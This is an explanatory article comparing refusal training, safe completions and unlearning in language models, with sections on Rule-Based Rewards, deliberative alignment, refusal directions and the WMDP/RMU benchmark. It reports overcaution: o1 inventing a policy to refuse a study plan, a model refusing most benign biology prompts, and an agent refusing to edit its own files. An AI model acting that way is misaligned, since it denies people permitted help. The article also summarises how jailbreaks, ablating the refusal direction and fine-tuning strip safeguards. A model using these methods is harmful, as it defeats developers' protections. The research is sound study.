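# Refusal training and safe completions compared with unlearning in frontier language models

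## Hazardous knowledge in language models and three ways of handling it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from so much text that they pick up facts useful for making weapons or breaking into computers. Refusal training, safe completions and unlearning are three methods for keeping a model from passing on such information. Refusal training is further training that teaches the model to decline requests its developer considers harmful. Safe-completion training teaches it to help as far as a written safety policy allows and to leave out the dangerous detail. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove certain knowledge or skills. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly use the first two methods and seldom try unlearning.

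### How a model picks up hazardous knowledge

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, write the probability of the token $y^i$, after a prompt $x$ and the part of the reply already written $y^{<i}$, as

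$$\pi_\theta(y^i \mid x, y^{<i}) = \frac{e^{z_\theta(y^i \mid x, y^{<i})}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_\theta(v \mid x, y^{<i})}}$$

Here $z_\theta$ is the raw score the model gives a token, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $\theta$ is the weights, the numbers (usually billions) that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. The probabilities add up to one, so training that lowers one token's probability has to raise the probability of others.

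In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't distinguish a paper that helps vaccine researchers from one that would help somebody make a virus spread faster, and the model has to learn virology to predict either one well. A developer can remove hazardous documents beforehand (data filtering), but the boundary between hazardous and harmless documents is blurry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) sorts biology into general facts about cells, expert virology such as methods for reconstructing viruses, and outright weapons recipes. Expert virology is hard to classify because legitimate researchers need it and an attacker would too. Even removing the recipes may not be enough. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*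 (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) warns that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability by combining individually harmless pieces of knowledge.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model replies, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example prompts paired with the replies the developer wants. Like pretraining, it raises the probability of the next token in the training text, but that text is much smaller and more carefully chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a number.

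Refusal training and safe-completion training both use these two techniques, and differ in which replies they treat as good. Unlearning also adjusts the weights of a finished model, but it starts from a set of examples to forget. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, roughly reverses pretraining by lowering the probability of the answers in that set. Because this tends to damage the rest of the model, developers usually add a term that rewards unchanged performance on a second set of examples to retain.

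### One question, three replies

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot which strategies car thieves find most effective. The person may be a car owner worried about theft, a crime novelist, or a car thief, and the wording doesn't show which. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses "dual-use" for information that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

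A hard refusal declines and offers nothing else, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI's earlier policy led to such replies. If a prompt asked for advice on wrongdoing, or looked too much like a prompt that did, the model was supposed to refuse outright. This denies help to the car owner as well as the thief. Refusing a harmless request is called an over-refusal.

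A safe completion is a partial answer. The later policy that Yuan and colleagues set out uses this question as an example and allows replies "only as broad overviews of commonly known methods". Such a reply might mention that thieves look for keys left in the car, exploit weaknesses in keyless entry or tow the vehicle away. It might then cover locks and trackers, but it would not explain how to defeat a particular lock. The later policy restricts replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, whereas the older one was based on the intent behind the prompt. If the user announces a plan to do harm, the later policy still requires a polite refusal, even of general information that it would otherwise allow.

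An unlearned model's reply is harder to predict, and published samples on other subjects vary widely. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) compares replies on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Most of the existing methods it tested produced gibberish on the questions the models were meant to forget. Some produced a fixed line such as "I'm not sure about that topic", but mostly gave it for questions the models were meant to keep answering too. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose models sometimes return strings that are not language. It argues that this can be preferable to a fluent wrong answer, which may mislead the reader, because obvious nonsense shows that the model is not providing knowledge. A developer could also replace the nonsense with a standard "I don't know" before the user sees it.

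Unlearning can damage a model's answers to questions it was not meant to affect. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports that one unlearned model, asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, repeated the word "here" over and over. The researchers selected prominent failures, so the example shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often.

Yang and colleagues trace the gibberish to the training objective, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answer without specifying what should become more likely instead. Unlearning is therefore negatively framed, while refusal training and safe completions are positively framed because they train the model towards a stated reply or a described kind of reply. This difference underlies the claim that a stated target is easier to train, and that this helps explain why frontier labs widely use refusals and safe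 completions but not unlearning. The division is not strict, because reinforcement learning also punishes bad replies, and an unlearning method that trains the model to answer "I'm not sure about that topic" has a definite target. The cases that follow test the claim.

### "Will not say" and "does not know"

A refusal and a successful deletion can look the same to a user. A chatbot that answers "I can't help with that" may be withholding the information or may not have it.

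An example in OpenAI's document shows the difference. When a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the recommended reply calculates it as $\frac{4}{3}\pi r^3$, because merely mentioning a bomb is no reason to refuse. When another user asks for the same volume as part of a request for help building the bomb, the recommended reply is a refusal. The model retains the formula in both conversations but has learned when to withhold it.

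*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) also provides internal evidence, comparing base models with their post-trained versions to see whether facts move. The researchers gave a model a true statement (that Paris is in France) and a false one that differed only in its subject (that Seattle is in France). They then copied the model's internal state from the true run into the false run, one position at a time. If the copy pushed the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", that position carried some of the knowledge. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of these effects in the base and fully post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. States copied from the base model into the post-trained one also nearly always worked, so the old representations of facts still function after post-training, although new ones develop beside them.

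Refusal behaved differently. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses, and Du and colleagues found that this direction differed between the base and post-trained models. The post-trained model's direction could make the base model refuse, but the base model's direction had little effect on the post-trained model. Post-training therefore seems to largely build or rebuild refusal while leaving facts stored in roughly the same place. This is indirect evidence about hazardous knowledge in frontier systems, because the models were small and the facts were things like which country a city is in. Still, there is no obvious reason why a fact about a pathogen would be stored very differently.

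Unlearning aims for a model that does not know the hazardous information, though a given method may not achieve this. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of particular training data on the model's weights, from suppression, which targets the model's outputs. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for a strict kind of removal, in which a model trained on data $D$ is updated to be approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on $D$ without the part to forget, $F$. By this standard, training a model to say "I don't know" teaches it to refuse and doesn't count as unlearning. Lower scores on questions about biological weapons aren't sufficient either, because they show a reduced capability without comparing the model to a retrained one.

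The strict definition suits a person who wants private records deleted, because the records can be listed. It fits hazardous knowledge badly. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget bomb-making" could mean blocking only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry, and a policy has to settle which. Barez and colleagues use a looser definition that is more practical here, under which the updated system should no longer exhibit or retain the knowledge and should perform the same on unrelated tasks. Showing that a model no longer retains knowledge is still hard. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which content that seemed forgotten came back after a paraphrase, a change of language or a small amount of further training, so a model's failure to answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

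### Three kinds of user

How much it matters whether the knowledge is still there depends on who is asking.

Most people type a question and take the reply they get. The contents of the weights hardly matter to them. A good reply omits dangerous detail where the policy forbids it and answers properly everywhere else. A model can fall short of this by being too cautious. A hard refusal fails the car owner, and an unlearned model that answers a question about mushrooms with gibberish also fails, even if nobody learns anything harmful from either.

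A persistent user works through the same chat window but keeps trying after the first refusal. This person rephrases the request, splits it into smaller ones or looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give a reply it was trained to withhold. Because the knowledge is still in the weights, the trained behaviour has to hold on every attempt, while the user needs only one failure, or several permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one. The case for unlearning is strongest here. Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model is safer even when a jailbreak succeeds, because the hazardous knowledge is no longer there to extract. Their argument assumes that the deletion was real and that the model cannot work the answer out again from what remains. Every message still passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can supplement the model's training with system-level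 safeguards, such as separate classifiers that screen the conversation and checks on the account.

None of this applies to someone who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it. Besides prompting the model cleverly, the user can train the refusals away. Retraining can also undo unlearning. Barez and colleagues point to a series of studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. Protection against this user depends on how much data, computing power and skill it takes to recover the knowledge, compared with learning it from another source.

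A company may keep its weights private but let customers fine-tune the model through its servers, which gives them part of a weight holder's power to change how the model behaves. For this case, Li and colleagues suggest that the provider run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into service. An open-weight developer cannot do this because it cannot intervene after someone downloads the weights.

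## GPT-4 to o3: training a model to refuse

OpenAI's refusal training became more explicit about the desired reply between GPT-4, released in 2023, and the later reasoning model o3. At first, people rated replies, and the model had to infer the policy from their preferences. OpenAI then wrote rules describing the desired replies, which another model could use to check them, and later trained its models on the text of the policy itself. Refusals became more accurate over this period, but the models also changed in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from describing the desired replies more clearly.

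### Human ratings and their gaps

GPT-4, like earlier GPT models, was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare several replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that models trained this way sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocuous requests or hedged excessively. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 replied that it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products, although cigarettes are legal. OpenAI says such faults can arise when the instructions to the people rating replies are not specific enough.

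*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with human safety ratings in OpenAI's experiments. Some raters, ranking replies to requests about self-harm, favoured ones that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. More seriously, the first model the researchers trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in their test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the ratings came with a bad example, so refusals appeared as good replies three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model therefore gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, even when the request was harmless. The safety ratings had this effect although they made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding refusals, marked as bad replies,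 to all the harmless prompts.

OpenAI had asked the raters for an ideal reply to each prompt, but the data had too few cases in which refusing was the mistake. This suggests that a developer needs to do more than state the reply it wants.

For GPT-4, OpenAI added a second source of reward by having GPT-4 itself classify each reply using a written rubric. One rubric has four options: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (evasive or rambling, for example), a reply containing disallowed content, and a safe reply that doesn't refuse. Training rewarded the model for refusing requests for harmful content and for answering prompts known to be safe. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it followed OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. The rubric was only one of many differences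 between the two models, and OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked.

### Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues took the rubric idea further with Rule-Based Rewards, a method that scores each reply against many small rules. They start from two written policies. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category one of three desired replies:

- A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
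- A request for methods of self-harm calls for a soft refusal, which also declines but acknowledges the person's emotional state.
- A request to classify or translate a text about something harmful calls for compliance, because the user isn't asking the model to produce anything harmful.

The researchers then break the policies into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or provides at least part of what the user asked for. Rules define which combinations are good. If the model should give a hard refusal, the ideal reply states that it can't help, provides none of what the user asked for and doesn't scold. A refusal that scolds ranks lower, and a reply that complies ranks lowest. If the model should comply, a complete and accurate answer ranks first, a less helpful answer second and a refusal last.

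A second language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the reply and judges each proposition. Mu and colleagues split the policy up because they had noticed models judge one narrow question more accurately than they apply a long policy. The grader's size still mattered a lot. On replies the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy and the smallest 43.8%. They used a grader trained only to be helpful, not to refuse, because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

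The grader's outputs enter the reward as probabilities. For a prompt $p$ and a reply $c$, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness alone. Each $\phi_i$ is a number describing the reply, usually the probability that a proposition is true, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that number counts. Each type of desired reply has about twenty of these numbers. Some combine several propositions into the probability that the reply belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal" or "disallowed".

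To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that deserved a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the disallowed content. For every pair in which $c_a$ is better than $c_b$, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr)$$

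The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least one point more than the worse one. For example, if the helpfulness model gives 2 points to working malware and 0 to a polite refusal, the rule-based part has to favour the refusal by at least 3 points. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers needed only 518 human-labelled replies to tune the grader's instructions. The language model first undergoes supervised fine-tuning on the ideal replies, then reinforcement learning on the total reward.

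Mu and colleagues compared the method with training on helpfulness alone and with training that added human safety ratings (after they had repaired the data). The first three columns of figures below come from evaluations in which researchers judged replies without knowing which model wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a low score in either pulls it down. For the last column, an automatic grader judged replies to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

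| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 | No disallowed content (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards refused 3% of harmless requests, against about 15% for the model trained on human ratings. But it was less safe, with disallowed content in about 4% of its replies to the WildChat prompts, against 0.2% for the other model. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, which may be reasonable for the subjects in this experiment (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm). A developer worried about biological weapons would probably accept more over-refusals to avoid a 4% rate of disallowed replies.

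The rule-trained model also did worse on refusal style. In a smaller set of models, the one trained on human ratings produced a hard refusal in exactly the desired form 94% of the time, compared with 77% for the rule-trained one and 0% for the helpfulness-only one. Both methods therefore taught the model to refuse, and the main advantage of the rules was in teaching it when not to. Adding them to the reward model built from human ratings reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points. General ability changed little, with the rule-trained model scoring 74.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 75.9% for the helpfulness-only model.

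The method suits behaviour that can be broken into easily judged statements, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that it would be harder to apply to something like essay quality. It may also be harder to apply to hazardous science. A grader can easily tell whether a reply contains an apology, but it is much harder to judge whether an explanation of virology contains one detail too many.

### Deliberative alignment

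With Rule-Based Rewards, only the grader is given the written policy. The model in training has to infer the policy from many scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method that also trains the model on the policy's wording. OpenAI used this method for o1 and o3, which are reasoning models that write a chain of thought before replying, where they can work through a problem in steps.

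OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained for helpfulness, without any safety data. It gives this model a prompt from a known safety category and the policy for that category. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI also instructs the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, and then to answer accordingly. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by a reply. A second model, which also has the policy text, filters out poor examples.

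OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt but keeps the chain of thought and the reply. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples trains the model to reason about a policy that is no longer in the prompt, which it can only do well by learning what the policy says. The model can then recall the relevant passage when a user asks something, so the full policy doesn't have to be included in every conversation. People don't have to write or label any of the replies.

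The reinforcement stage used a reward model with access to the safety policy. According to Yuan and colleagues, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. So although the model reasoned more elaborately, it still mostly chose between answering and declining.

In one sample OpenAI published, a user disguises a request for help with hiding payments from the police. In its chain of thought, the model identifies the request, notes that the disguise appears to be an attempt to get around the policy, and reviews the relevant rule before refusing. A model that has to reply immediately can't work through these steps first.

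The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that doesn't reason before replying. Both were almost perfect on the standard test for disallowed content, so OpenAI had built a harder one, on which GPT-4o gave safe replies 71% of the time and o1 92%. Over-refusal fell slightly on XSTest, a public set of harmless questions with alarming wording (such as "How can I kill a Python process?"), where GPT-4o answered 92.4% and o1 94%. The biggest change was on harmless requests that combined text and an image, of which GPT-4o answered 48% and o1 96%. On harmful requests of this kind, safe replies fell from 99% with GPT-4o to 96% with o1.

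OpenAI also tested o1 and GPT-4o on four sets of known jailbreaks, and o1 did significantly better. The largest gains came on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark. OpenAI's version of the score is demanding because it counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each harmful request.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, since o1 was also a more capable model with time to reason. *STAIR* (2025) offers a cleaner test because it scores two open reasoning models before and after the same kind of training. One was a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's outputs. Its StrongREJECT score, on a scale where 1 is safest, rose from 0.56 to 0.98 on plain harmful requests and from 0.30 to 0.58 under one type of jailbreak. The other model, OpenO1, improved from 0.68 to 0.90 on plain requests but only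 from 0.34 to 0.38 under the same jailbreak. The training helped both models with plain requests, but its benefit under the jailbreak differed greatly between them. *STAIR* proposed a rival method, which scored higher, so its authors had no particular reason to get the most out of this one.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, considers the method good at its narrow purpose but points out that people had developed the test jailbreaks against models trained without it. He expected new jailbreaks aimed at the chain of thought. His larger worry is that the method only makes a model better at applying written rules. If the rules are wrong, or the model has other aims, careful reasoning about the rules doesn't help and may make matters worse.

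Reasoning about rules also produced a new kind of mistake, inventing them. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over about 100,000 chains of thought from o1-preview, an early version of o1, and found 91 (0.09%) in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. The prompts were synthetic, so the rate among real users might differ. In an example from o1, a user wanted help with a study plan for a university application. The model recalled in its chain of thought that universities warn applicants against using AI, concluded that helping would be a form of cheating, and replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", although no rule prohibited it from helping.

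With this method, refusals still depended on how a request was phrased. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 fully answered one question about igniting fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words.

### What refusal training changes inside a model

Du and colleagues found that post-training leaves facts roughly where they were in the model and largely builds or rebuilds refusal. Other researchers have studied how much of the reply this refusal behaviour covers and how the model represents it internally.

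Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and measured, at each position $k$ in the answer, how differently the two versions predicted the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

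$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v \in V} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The divergence between the base model and the safety-trained model is zero when both give every token the same probability. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins. If a reply gets past its opening without a refusal, the trained model continues much as the base model would.

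The trained Llama model began its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama base model, which had no refusal training, begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the model that a sentence starting with "I cannot" rarely goes on to provide what was asked for. Refusal training can therefore succeed by making a few opening words more likely, without changing anything else.

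Qi and colleagues suggest why training has this result. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example refusals, and they don't naturally write replies that give half of a dangerous answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what would come next. The same reasoning should apply to Rule-Based Rewards, which also score the model's own replies. Specifying a reply therefore seems to have a weakness, because the model may learn the easiest way to produce it. This also helps explain why retraining open weights can remove refusals so easily.

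Later work treats this shallowness as a result of training methods, which developers can change. Qi and colleagues extended the effect further into the reply by adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly across the whole reply as a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

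Researchers have also traced refusal to models' internal activity. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which researchers treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept can correspond to a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

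Later research has upheld the practical result but found that refusal involves more than one direction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, examined 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including harmful requests, requests beyond its abilities and questions too vague to answer. Each set gave a different direction. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, harmful or not. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more detail.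 Refusal does have several parts, though, because removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals but left a good share of the others.

The training data also seems to influence this structure. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can make refusal harder to remove.

There is also evidence that a model can recognize harm without refusing. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and under some jailbreaks the refusal disappeared while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal of harm grew stronger as a harmful reply went on, although the signal was clear only when the researchers inserted one of the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. These results are encouraging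 for defenders because, if the model already represents the harm, a developer can try to strengthen the link between that signal and the model's behaviour instead of teaching the distinction from scratch.

### Over-refusal and how researchers measure it

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, as the first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human ratings did. Developers therefore test for over-refusal separately by counting how many harmless requests the model declines. Models that comply with fewer harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones. Mu and colleagues saw this when they varied the proportion of training prompts that called for refusal, and Joad and colleagues saw it when they strengthened refusal directly. Better training can still reduce both errors, as it mostly did for o1 compared with GPT-4o.

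Measuring over-refusal requires deciding which requests are harmless, and that isn't always obvious. When Mu and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones, people agreed with only 85% of the labels for compliance, against 90% of those for a hard refusal. Evaluators also have to decide whether an evasive or partial reply counts as a refusal, and large tests usually use another language model to do this.

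XSTest and similar sets mostly catch models that refuse harmless requests because they contain a frightening word, which current models seldom do. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran several of these sets on six recent models and found that nearly every model got nearly every question right on the classic ones. Over-refusal persists, but it has become more concentrated in specialist subjects, where harmless and dangerous requests look alike.

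*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the prompts overall, including 91.7% of the benign group and all of the borderline group. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% overall, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused less than 1%. The benign group had only 12 prompts, each run five times, so its exact percentage is uncertain, but no plausible error would explain the gap between the models. Neither extreme looks well calibrated. A biologist would find Opus 4.7 nearly useless for this work, and a model that refuses almost nothing has presumably learned little about which biology requests to refuse.

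The refusal rates also depended on how the researchers framed the prompts. One change of framing raised Nova Pro's rate from 0.6% to 86.7%, while Opus 4.7's stayed above 94% throughout. A single refusal rate can therefore reflect the test as much as the model. It can also combine the model's trained refusals with blocks by the provider's classifiers, so *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* recorded those blocks separately.

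Over-refusal takes another form when a model works as an agent on a long task with files and tools. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents machine-learning research tasks, found that Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its own workspace for someone else's untrusted code. It then declined to edit them, sometimes announcing a security review first, and the run ended with no changes to the program it was supposed to improve. The researchers responded by adding a general preamble to every agent's instructions. A test made of single questions would miss this kind of failure, because the user's request was harmless and the model misinterpreted its surroundings.

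## WMDP: training a model to lose hazardous knowledge, and testing whether it is gone

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in a model's weights. In 2024, Li and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other organisations, tried to remove it. They published WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an unlearning method. Researchers still use both to evaluate new unlearning methods. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests its new method on WMDP and compares it with RMU, using two small models, the larger with 7 billion parameters.

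RMU lowered scores on hazardous questions almost to the level of guessing and barely changed scores on general ones. Other researchers then recovered most of the knowledge the models seemed to have lost. Most of the work since has examined what a low score on WMDP means.

### What the questions cover

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model could help. In cybersecurity the steps run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in. In chemistry they run from obtaining materials to deploying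 a weapon. The biology questions cover subjects such as past bioweapons programmes and expert virology.

A public test containing weapons instructions would help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as a prerequisite technique or one component of a larger method. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.

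The questions are thus a proxy, and a low score supports a firmer conclusion than a high one. A model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon, but one that does well may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan that works.

Li and colleagues checked the proxy with 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. The check covered only one model and one subject, but it is some evidence that unlearning the public material also affects related, more dangerous material.

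WMDP's multiple-choice questions test whether a model can pick out a right answer, but not whether it can explain one usefully or carry out a long project. Guessing alone scores 25% on average. Many of the biology questions also came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may answer them correctly from memory without understanding much.

### How RMU works

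A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations at one fairly early layer (layer 7 in Zephyr) whenever the text is hazardous, so the later layers receive little usable information.

The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference. It draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one, and holds it fixed for the whole of training. For hazardous text, the loss is

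$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation vector that the model in training gives token $t$ at the chosen layer, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the passage, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The loss reaches zero when every token of every hazardous passage produces the same meaningless vector, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. For ordinary text, a second loss penalises any departure from the frozen copy:

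$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts (1,200 for Zephyr). It changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, and uses at most 500 updates, far fewer than pretraining.

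An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues found that this direction made no difference, so they replaced it with a random one, which worked equally well. The method worked by making the activations much larger, which seems to leave the later layers unable to process them.

The hazardous text for biology came from the scientific papers the team had used to write the questions, and the hazardous text for cybersecurity came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model never trained on the questions themselves. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The team had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but found that RMU worked better when the hazardous and ordinary texts were clearly different, because closely related text tended to re-teach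 what the other half of the loss was removing. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

RMU fits neither the positive nor the negative framing exactly. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of an answer and has no natural stopping point, whereas RMU moves the model's activations toward an exact target and is finished once they reach it. But that target doesn't correspond to any particular words, so the model's reply is still unspecified. When Li and colleagues attacked an unlearned model with hazardous questions, it produced gibberish.

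### Scores before and after

The team applied RMU to three open models. MMLU tests broad academic knowledge, and OpenAI also used it with Rule-Based Rewards. MT-Bench tests conversation, with GPT-4 grading the replies. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
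| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The biology result is more striking because the models started with higher biology scores. It was also far better than the results of earlier methods, three of which the team tried on Zephyr. The one that lowered the biology score most brought it down to 43.8%, but the model's MT-Bench score dropped to 1.43. Another barely changed the biology score (59.5%) but reduced MT-Bench to 1.00, so it ruined the model as an assistant without removing most of the hazardous knowledge.

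However, MMLU's average over 57 subjects hides larger losses in the subjects closest to the hazardous material. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, about what guessing would give, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Its scores fell only about five points on college biology and one point on college computer science. Li and colleagues describe the lost material as introductory and acknowledge that RMU unlearned too much.

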